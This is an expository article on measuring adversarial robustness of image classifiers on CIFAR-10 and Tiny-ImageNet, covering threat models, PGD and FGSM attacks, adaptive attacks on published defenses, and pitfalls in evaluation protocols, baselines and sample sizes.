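# Measuring adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

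## Robust accuracy, the two datasets, and what makes an attack adaptive

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice, yet a network that recognises a photograph of a truck may label the altered copy a frog. Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's research groups demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) counted more than 200 papers proposing defenses, which are changes to a classifier, its training or its input processing meant to make the alterations harmless. Few of these defenses held up, and in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute much of this failure to how researchers test them.

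Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image within a fixed limit. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly, is easy to measure by running the classifier and counting. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the worst of an enormous number of allowed changes, which random trials are unlikely to find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Evaluators therefore search for failures deliberately by attacking the classifier, and the robust accuracy they report depends on how well they search.

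### Distances, limits and threat models

Let f be a classifier and x an image whose true label is y. An image x′ is an adversarial example for x if f(x′) ≠ y and x′ lies within a distance ε of x. The number ε is the perturbation limit. Most evaluations use one of two distances, where j runs over all the colour values in the image:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_j |x'_j-x_j| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j (x'_j-x_j)^2}$$

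The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ limit allows the attacker to change every value at once by up to the limit. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the usual limit on an attack is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. This means the attacker may change each red, green and blue value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by up to 8 in either direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes this limit as ε = 8, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) writes it as 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if all of them change by the full 8/255, the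 total change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The same ε therefore sets a very different task under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so a robust accuracy can't be interpreted unless the distance is reported with it.

No classifier can do better than guessing when the ℓ∞ limit is 0.5 or more on the 0-to-1 scale, because an attacker can turn any picture solid grey. Mądry and colleagues point to a published paper that made an impossible claim of 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, based on a single weak attack.

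The distance and the limit are part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker's goal is. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label. Robust accuracy normally refers to the untargeted case, which is harder for the defender.

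A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and how the defense works, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and lets the defender keep secret only what is easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract. A defense may therefore keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for every image, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time, since a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

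These distance limits don't describe real attackers well, since a real attacker can rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend the limits, arguing that they are exact enough to test and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

For a test set of n images with their labels, robust accuracy at limit ε is

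$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

Here D is the chosen distance, and the term in bold is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is 0 if the classifier mislabels any allowed x′. Since the unmodified image is an allowed x′, an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as an error, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Some papers count only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which makes the percentage higher for the same model. Equivalently, robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose nearest adversarial example is farther away than ε. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, also use distance, reporting the mean distance to the adversarial examples they found.

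Nobody can compute the minimum by trying everything. At ±8 each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings, which makes about 10^3780 allowed versions of one CIFAR-10 picture. An attack tries a few of them. Write a(x) for the image that attack a produces from x. Because a(x) is only one of the allowed images, the classifier's score on it is at least as high as the minimum, and averaging over the test set gives

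$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)$$

A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed one can mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed it. Too few steps, a badly chosen objective and a bug in the attack code all make the defense look more robust than it is. The slack is the gap between measured and true robust accuracy.

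Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given image will make the network misclassify it. Every certified image therefore counts towards robust accuracy, while an uncertified image may or may not be robust. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs wherever they are available, but note that, as of 2019, the methods often worked only on networks designed to suit them, and the best defenses without proofs had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher. A proof also gives no guarantee for images it wasn't run on.

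Suppose an evaluator has ten test images and two attacks, A and B.

| Images | Under attack A | Under attack B | Counts as robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | correct | correct | yes |
| 6–7 | correct | wrong | no |
| 8 | wrong | correct | no |
| 9–10 | wrong | wrong | no |

Seven images survive attack A and six survive attack B, but only five survive both, so the evaluator should report 50%. Reporting the stronger attack alone would give 60% and averaging the two would give 65%. Both are too high, because the definition takes the minimum for each image, and an attacker can use A on image 8 and B on image 6. Athalye and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count, as do Carlini and colleagues, who note that the strongest single attack usually comes close to it. The ten-point gap here suggests that each attack is missing images it should break. A third attack could lower the 50% further.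 If a certificate covered three of the five surviving images, the true value would lie between 30% and 50%.

### PGD and adversarial training

Most attacks search with gradients. A classifier's loss L is a number that rises as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label, and the gradient of L with respect to the image shows, for every colour value, in which direction a small change raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one update:

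$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}}L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each value, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value past the limit back to it. Take a colour value of 100 with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the search starts at the original value and the gradient points upward five times in a row, the first four steps take the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection keeps it at 108 on the fifth. The method is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Under an ℓ2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and the projection shortens the total change to length ε if it is longer. A single sign step of size ε from the original image is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and much weaker attack.

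Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much better solutions than PGD. The networks in that experiment had informative gradients, though, so the conjecture is not a reason to trust PGD against a defense with gradient masking. Gradient masking makes a defense's gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

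The same paper turned the attack into a defense, adversarial training, which remains the reference point for much of what follows. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst allowed version of each image, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, where δ is a change within the limit. PGD produces an altered copy of every image in a training batch, and the optimiser updates the weights on these copies with the correct labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8. Clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network was the same throughout, so the ten-point drop from FGSM to twenty-step PGD came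 from a better search for δ.

### CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap, and neither the automobile class nor the truck class includes pickup trucks.

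Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, the large photograph collection. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 200 classes of 64×64 colour images, each with 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images, for totals of 100,000, 10,000 and 10,000. The organisers released the test images without labels, according to Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet*, a page in a software library's documentation. Students in Stanford's CS231n, a course that offered the dataset as a class project, had to send their predictions to an evaluation server. Checking whether an attack has succeeded requires the true label, so robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet ordinarily refers to the validation images.

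Researchers use images this small mainly because attacks and adversarial training require so much computation. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Running one attack for 100 steps on 10,000 images, from a single starting point each, takes a million gradient computations, and Carlini and colleagues say that attacks at the 8/255 limit can take up to 1,000 steps to converge. Adversarial training with seven steps adds seven gradient computations to each ordinary training update. The computation also grows with image size. A Tiny-ImageNet image has 12,288 colour values, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and a common ImageNet classifier takes images of 299×299 pixels, which have about 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Athalye and colleagues attacked the entire CIFAR-10 test set but only 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, and they noted, citing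 earlier work, that adversarial training had proved difficult at ImageNet scale.

Athalye and colleagues consider an untargeted error on ImageNet less meaningful because the classifier may only have mistaken a German shepherd for a Doberman. CIFAR-10's ten broad classes mostly avoid this problem.

A simple dataset can make a defense look better than it is. MNIST, which consists of grey 28×28 images of handwritten digits, was once the default test for defenses. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that used unusual statistical components to identify adversarial images, and found that it worked on MNIST because of the blank margin. Border pixels in real digits are almost always zero, and the attack had put faint values there. On CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame, they found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images. Because a defense that works on one dataset may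 be exploiting an accident of that dataset, there is good reason to test on Tiny-ImageNet as well, which has twenty times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

### Oblivious, standard and adaptive attacks

Even with the dataset, distance metric and ε fixed, measured accuracy can change by tens of points depending on how the attack relates to the defense. In an oblivious attack, the attacker makes the images against the undefended classifier, then gives them to the defended one. Carlini and Wagner call this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary. Mądry and colleagues ran a similar attack on their adversarially trained network, using images made against a copy with ordinary training. The network's accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% on clean images. Running PGD directly on the network reduced its accuracy to 45.8%.

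A standard attack, such as PGD with default settings, runs a fixed procedure on the whole defended model. The usual choice today is AutoAttack, a ready-made ensemble of four attacks. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense, using knowledge of that defense. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker must build it after the defenders have completely specified the defense. If the defenders then repair the defense, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the evaluator has to design a new one. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a model's evaluation on test data.

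In the literature, the term "non-adaptive" can refer to either of the first two settings. Carlini used it in 2018 for attackers limited to existing algorithms, which describes a standard attack. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues used it the same way, judged such evaluations to be "of very limited utility", and then dismissed the zero-knowledge attacker "along the same lines". The term also fits the zero-knowledge setting, since an attacker who does not know that a defense exists can hardly have adapted to it. The two settings can give very different numbers, so a reader who sees "robust to non-adaptive attacks" has to find out which model supplied the gradients. Carlini and Wagner had included the zero-knowledge setting in 2017 only to show that some defenses failed even there. In the 2019 paper, they regretted not having made this explicit and asked others to stop citing their 2017 paper to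 justify zero-knowledge evaluations.

Carlini argues against relying on fixed attacks by analogy with a toy cipher. Suppose a cipher shifts each letter by 13 places, and the known attack shifts it back by 13. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but adds no security.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, but the attack is adaptive only if it is designed to account for the defense. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, is a defense that switches off neurons at random. Its inventors had full access to their own network but tested it with a single gradient step that did not account for the randomness. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

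An attack designed for a specific defense can also be weak. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of zeros and ones, which blocks gradients. Its inventors wrote a white-box attack for the encoding, trained the network against it, and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Adversarial images made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding lowered accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then substituted a smooth function for the encoding when computing gradients and lowered it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that measures how much a network's answers vary under random disturbance. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from their first tailored attack, because the scale of their loss function varied too widely for gradient descent to make progress. They defeated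 the detector only after switching to a different loss function.

### Adaptive testing from 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Defenders had largely failed to classify adversarial images correctly, and these methods were meant to detect and reject them instead. Several had performed very well against weak attacks. One CIFAR-10 detector, which uses the network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial images from FGSM and another simple method. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. Their attack tailored to the detector evaded it completely, with changes to the images that were still invisible.

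The gap was wider on MNIST. A network with an extra output class for adversarial images detected 98.5% of the oblivious attacks, but when Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 distance they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Six of the ten methods did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against oblivious attacks. Against tailored attacks, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

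A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed but did not prove white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. They could not invalidate the original claim for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which their summary lists at 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The remaining defense, a variant of adversarial training, had claimed much less robustness.

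*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that inventors tested almost none of their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures come from the two earlier studies, so they probably describe only the defenses sampled there, not the whole field. Athalye and colleagues wrote that all of the nine defenses they examined were presented as robust against adaptive, white-box attackers. If the one-third figure refers to those nine, the inventors of most of them had not tested that claim with adaptive attacks.

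Defenses did not improve as much as evaluation practice did. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defenses, nearly all with an adaptive evaluation in the original paper, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without new techniques. Defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to change it for their own. The attack was adaptive against the defense it was designed for, but against the new one it was just a standard attack.

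## Choosing the test images, the perturbation limit and the baseline

Before running any attack, an evaluator has to decide which images to attack and how much the attacker may change them. Showing that a defense helps also requires a baseline model without the defense. Each of these choices can shift the result by several points, and the reported gains of many new defenses are no larger than that.

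### The CIFAR-10 conventions

Most evaluators on CIFAR-10 attack all 10,000 test images, under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 moves each colour value by about 2.3/255 if it is spread evenly, but it can move a few values by far more than 8/255, so each limit allows some changes that the other excludes.

Some papers give attack success rates instead of robust accuracy. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) covers all 10,000 test images in a fixed order but computes the success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. A model with 85% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 51%, not 60%. A model with 70% clean accuracy and a 30% success rate has a lower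 robust accuracy, 49%, even though attacks on it succeed less often.

The limit also varies slightly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, marks seven entries in its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list as using 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, gives its default limit as "0.031 (8/255)", although 8/255 is closer to 0.0314. On the leaderboard, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues falls from 87.14% clean accuracy to 44.04% robust accuracy, an average of 5.4 points for each 1/255. At that rate, a difference of 0.1/255 would change robust accuracy by about half a point, which is often more than the gap between neighbouring entries.

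### Normalisation, clipping and rounding

A much larger error comes from applying the limit on the wrong scale. Most image classifiers first normalise their input: they subtract a mean m from each colour value x and divide by a standard deviation s, giving z = (x − m)/s. For the red values in CIFAR-10, s is about 0.247 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the attack code works on z but uses a limit meant for x, the attacker gets only

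$$|x'-x| = s\,|z'-z| \le 0.247\cdot\frac{8}{255}\approx\frac{1.98}{255}$$

The evaluator reports a limit of 8/255 when the real one is about 2/255. If accuracy fell linearly as the limit grew, this mistake would raise the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 44% to about 76%. The mistake is easy to miss because the attack still runs and still lowers accuracy.

The simplest fix is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on unnormalised colour values. Alternatively, the evaluator can divide both the limit and the step size by s for each colour channel, which turns 8/255 into about 0.127 for red. Either way, it is worth converting the attacked images back to the original scale and measuring the largest change. PGD almost always pushes some values all the way to the limit, so a maximum near 2/255 instead of 8/255 means that the limit was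 applied to normalised values without rescaling.

The attacked image must also remain valid, with every colour value between 0 and 255. Under a limit of 8, a value of 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255. An attack that ignores this range can produce invalid images and make a defense look weaker than it is. Clipping values to the range only after the last step can make the defense look stronger than it is, because the attack may have relied on changes that clipping removes. PGD should clip at every step, when it also projects the perturbation back within the limit.

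On the normalised scale, red values with a mean of about 0.491 run from roughly −1.99 to 2.06 instead of from 0 to 1. Code that clips them to between 0 and 1 forces every red value to between 125 and 188 on the 0-to-255 scale, which damages the image before the attack starts.

Attacks usually compute with fractions, whereas image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding an attacked image to save it can undo an attack that only just crossed the decision boundary. Rounding never breaks an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, since a change of at most 8 steps still rounds to at most 8. A limit of 0.031 is only about a tenth of a step smaller, but it restricts each value in a stored image to a change of at most 7 steps. Rounding can push a CIFAR-10 image slightly past an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, because the rounding errors over the whole image have a combined length of about 0.06.

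Standard attacks normally skip the rounding. This gives the attacker a slightly larger set of images, so true robust accuracy can't be higher without rounding than with it. An evaluator who rounds should check the label and the distance again afterwards, and treat both models in a comparison the same way.

### Tiny-ImageNet has no settled protocol

Tiny-ImageNet has no public test labels, so researchers generally report results on the validation images, as *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) do. They agree less on the rest of the protocol. The certification work uses a seven-layer network and a perturbation limit of 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Work on attacks more often uses 8/255.

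Image size also matters. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu et al., 2025) uses 64×64 images. Shrinking them to 32×32 speeds up training but removes three quarters of the colour values and much of the detail that separates 200 classes, so a result at that size is for a different task, even with the same ε.

Tiny-ImageNet also seems to have no maintained leaderboard like those RobustBench keeps for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *PRBench* (2025) includes Tiny-ImageNet, but it mainly benchmarks probabilistic robustness, which concerns random changes to an image rather than the worst allowed change. Anyone comparing Tiny-ImageNet results therefore has to collect them from separate papers and check the protocols by hand.

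Ma and colleagues adjust each input image at test time to undo a possible attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales signals inside the network. *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains the network together with a second network that guides it. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the 500 training images per class with at most 50 artificial ones. The table gives robust accuracies in percent for each method and its paper's own comparison model.

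| Source | Network | ℓ∞ limit | Attack | Comparison model | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 16.42 (adversarial training) | 18.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 0.031 | AutoAttack | 13.78 (adversarial training) | 16.96 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 18.79 (adversarial training) | 20.43 |
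| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 0.031 | AutoAttack | 18.32 (LBGAT, an earlier guided method) | 19.51 |
| Ma and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 21.36 (adversarial training) | 35.90 |
| Li and colleagues | small ConvNet, 50 training images per class | 2/255 | PGD | 3.14 (D4M, an earlier distillation method) | 4.92 |

Comparing the two figures within a row is safer than comparing figures across rows. The two WideResNet-34-10 results are the closest match between papers, with the same network and attack and almost the same perturbation limit. But the difference between 20.43% and 19.51% still doesn't show which method is better, because the training differed in other ways too.

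The results for the smaller networks show how much this can matter. PreActResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18 that reorders the operations inside each block, and both papers report adversarial training as a comparison. The two comparison models still differ by 2.64 points, more than the 1.83 points gained by the module of Gonçalves and colleagues. The best small network of Liu and colleagues beats the comparison model of Gonçalves and colleagues by only 0.54 points.

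The 35.90% that Ma and colleagues report under AutoAttack is far above the other results, and it is too high. The same defended model scored 22.55% under single-step FGSM, and its true robust accuracy can't exceed that, so AutoAttack must have missed many adversarial images. Their "worst" column is also hard to interpret because it mixes perturbation limits. The worst result for adversarial training, 8.95%, comes from an attack with an ℓ2 limit of 4, while the worst for their own method comes from FGSM under the ℓ∞ limit. On a 64×64 image, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.48, so the ℓ2 limit of 4 allows every image that the ℓ∞ limit allows and many more. True robust accuracy under the ℓ2 limit must therefore be 22.55% or less, but their model scored 44.45% under the ℓ2 attack.

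Li and colleagues' result isn't directly comparable with the others because they used a smaller perturbation limit and different training data. Using a different attack is enough on its own to make two results incomparable. Gonçalves and colleagues' ResNet-18 comparison model had an accuracy of 19.91% under 100-step PGD and 16.42% under AutoAttack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 20.82% for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, but this was measured under PGD, so it can't be compared with the 18.25% in the table.

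### How many images are enough

Attacking fewer images saves time but makes the result less certain. If a model has robust accuracy p and the evaluator draws n test images at random, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 points for 100 images, 4.3 for 512, 3.1 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. Quadrupling the number of images halves the margin. Evaluations of slow purification defenses often use 512 images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images, which gives a margin of at most about 3.1 points. At 20% accuracy, a typical level on Tiny-ImageNet, the margin for 10,000 images is 0.8 points.

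The margin describes how much the score could change with another draw of similar images, but it doesn't include slack. A weak attack on 10,000 images gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If the difference under study is large, it may therefore be better to test fewer images and spend the money saved on a stronger attack.

A comparison between two models needs fewer images if both face the same ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, model A survives the attack on 500 and model B on 520. If the evaluator had drawn a separate sample for each model, the margin on the two-point difference would be 4.4 points, and the result would mean little. With the same images, those on which both models succeed or both fail cancel out. Let b be the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. The difference and its margin are

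$$\frac{c-b}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If b is 20 and c is 40, the difference is 2.0 points with a margin of 1.5. The evaluator should pair the original images, not the attacked ones. Each model needs its own attack, because adversarial images made against A would be a non-adaptive attack on B.

Even a clear paired result applies only to the two networks tested. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the images, so training the same method with a different seed produces a different network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* reports averages over three seeds on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM, a fast form of adversarial training with a single gradient step, reached 20.58% with a standard deviation of 0.49, and adding a component called LAP brought it to 20.82% with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 0.24-point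 gain is smaller than the standard deviation of N-FGSM alone, so three seeds are not enough to establish it. LAP clearly helped another single-step method, R-FGSM, which rose from 0.00% to 19.03%.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final stage for existing robust classifiers, which assigns labels by distance to class averages. To save computation, Wang used a fixed 25% of the CIFAR-10 test images, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Wang reports that the resulting accuracies, including those of the comparison models, are about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench.

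The four CIFAR-10 comparison models differ from their leaderboard scores by 0.0 to 0.6 points. Wang attributes the differences to borderline images on which the shorter attack fails. That is plausible, but the random choice of images alone could produce differences of this size, because near 70% accuracy a random quarter of the test set estimates the full-set score only to within about 1.6 points.

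Wang argues that the offset doesn't affect comparisons because every model faced the same settings, but the same settings can produce different offsets for different models. The comparison models have ordinary gradients, whereas Wang acknowledges that the new stage obstructs gradient attacks and adds substitute models to the attack for that reason. Forty steps may be enough to attack the comparison models but too few to attack the model with the new stage. The new stage also computes some of its class averages from the other images in the batch, so the label it gives an image can depend on those images, which makes batch size and image order part of the protocol.

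### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

During training, researchers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, and must pick one to evaluate. With ordinary training, the last checkpoint is usually a reasonable choice. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, while on the test images it peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and then declines. This decline is called robust overfitting. When they stopped plain adversarial training near the peak, it matched the gains of almost all the newer training methods they considered.

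A new method can therefore appear to improve robustness when it only delays the decline. Gonçalves and colleagues, for example, train all their models for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. With this kind of schedule, robustness is likely to peak soon after epoch 75. Comparing methods at epoch 100 would favour whichever overfits less, while comparing each at its own peak might show no difference. Both comparisons can be useful, but comparing the new method's peak checkpoint with the baseline's final checkpoint would add the baseline's decline to the claimed gain.

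Choosing the peak checkpoint on the same images used for the final result biases the reported accuracy upward. Each checkpoint's score depends partly on luck, and the highest score is likely to be one of the luckier ones. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator reports the best of their scores on 1,000 images. The standard error of each score is 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by 1.54 standard errors on average, or 2.4 points. With 10,000 images, the excess would be 0.8 points. The real bias is smaller because checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes.

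The remedy is to set aside some training images, run PGD on them at each checkpoint, choose the most robust checkpoint, and attack the reported images only at that checkpoint. On Tiny-ImageNet, 25 images per class would make a selection set of 5,000 and leave 95,000 for training. The validation images on Tiny-ImageNet are usually the ones in the reported result, so a separate set for choosing the checkpoint matters more there than on CIFAR-10.

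### Matching the baseline

Published figures for plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 differ widely. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists the model of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, Gonçalves and colleagues report 48.18%, and Liu and colleagues report 51.69%. Liu and colleagues use a perturbation limit of 0.031, which explains perhaps half a point of the difference. They cite Rice, Wong and Kolter for their version, so early stopping probably accounts for some of the rest.

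Whether a new method seems to work depends on which of these figures is used as the baseline. With their module, Gonçalves and colleagues raise the same architecture from 48.18% to 51.62%, a gain of 3.44 points. The gain disappears when the baseline is the figure from Liu and colleagues, though the module might also improve that stronger baseline. A baseline therefore has to be well trained as well as similar. If it scores much lower than others have obtained with the same method, that is a reason to check its training first.

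The baseline should use the same network as the defense because larger networks are usually more robust. On RobustBench, networks trained with the same recipe from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and one million synthetic images score 56.66% for a PreActResNet-18, 60.73% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for a WideResNet-70-16. A defense that adds many weights should be compared with a baseline of similar size. The module of Gonçalves and colleagues adds only 0.27 million weights to the 11.17 million of a ResNet-18, so size is unlikely to explain its gain.

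Training data can matter even more. Many recent models train on synthetic images, which a generative model produces in the style of the dataset. On the leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 trained without synthetic images reaches 57.14%, while another trained with 50 million reaches 70.69%, although the training methods also differ. The leaderboard's extra-data column doesn't count synthetic images. A reader who selects only models listed as using no extra data may therefore still be comparing a network trained on 50,000 photographs with one also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

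Training length is harder to match for the largest models. Wang notes that one leading CIFAR-10 model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and so added the new final stage to released networks instead of training from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the new stage was trained adversarially for one epoch with the released weights frozen. The main results compare the modified networks with the originals, which did not receive that extra epoch. Gains range from 1.6 to 5.6 points, with the largest on the weakest of the four networks, and the extra training could explain part of them. A fairer baseline would train the original final layer for one more epoch, on the same images and with the same loss, and choose its checkpoint by the same rule.

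## Running standard attacks and reading the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

Once the images, the limit and the baseline are fixed, the evaluator starts with standard attacks, because they take little compute and other researchers have run them too, which makes the results comparable. The results still depend on the attack's settings. Two people can run PGD on the same network with the same limit and get very different accuracies because one of them chose a poor step size or a loss function with no usable gradient.

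### FGSM and the step size of PGD

FGSM treats the loss as a straight line around the original image x. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$$

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the right-hand side is largest when every colour value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, which gives δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL). If the loss were linear all the way to the limit, no other allowed change would raise the loss more, but in practice it usually curves before that.

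Networks trained on FGSM images sometimes resist FGSM but fail against attacks with several steps. Testing with FGSM alone would miss this problem, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) lists an ImageNet classifier trained this way with a perturbation limit of 6/255. It labelled 48.55% of clean images correctly, but only 0.08% after a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

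PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can adjust when the gradient changes direction, if its steps are the right size. Suppose the loss depends on a single colour value that may change by up to 8 in either direction. The loss peaks when the value has risen by 3, and the classifier is wrong only between 2.5 and 3.5. FGSM moves straight to 8 and misses this range. PGD with steps of 2 alternates between 2 and 4 for as long as it runs. With steps of 16, it alternates between 8 and −8. With steps of 0.08, it only reaches 1.6 after twenty steps. With steps of 1, it finds the error on the third step.

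PGD also gets stuck in cycles in practice. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) adds a check that ends the search on an image once PGD starts to cycle. This removed about 90% of the iterations on most of the ImageNet models in the study, and 42% on the model where it helped least, without changing robust accuracy. A large number of steps is therefore poor evidence that an attack is strong.

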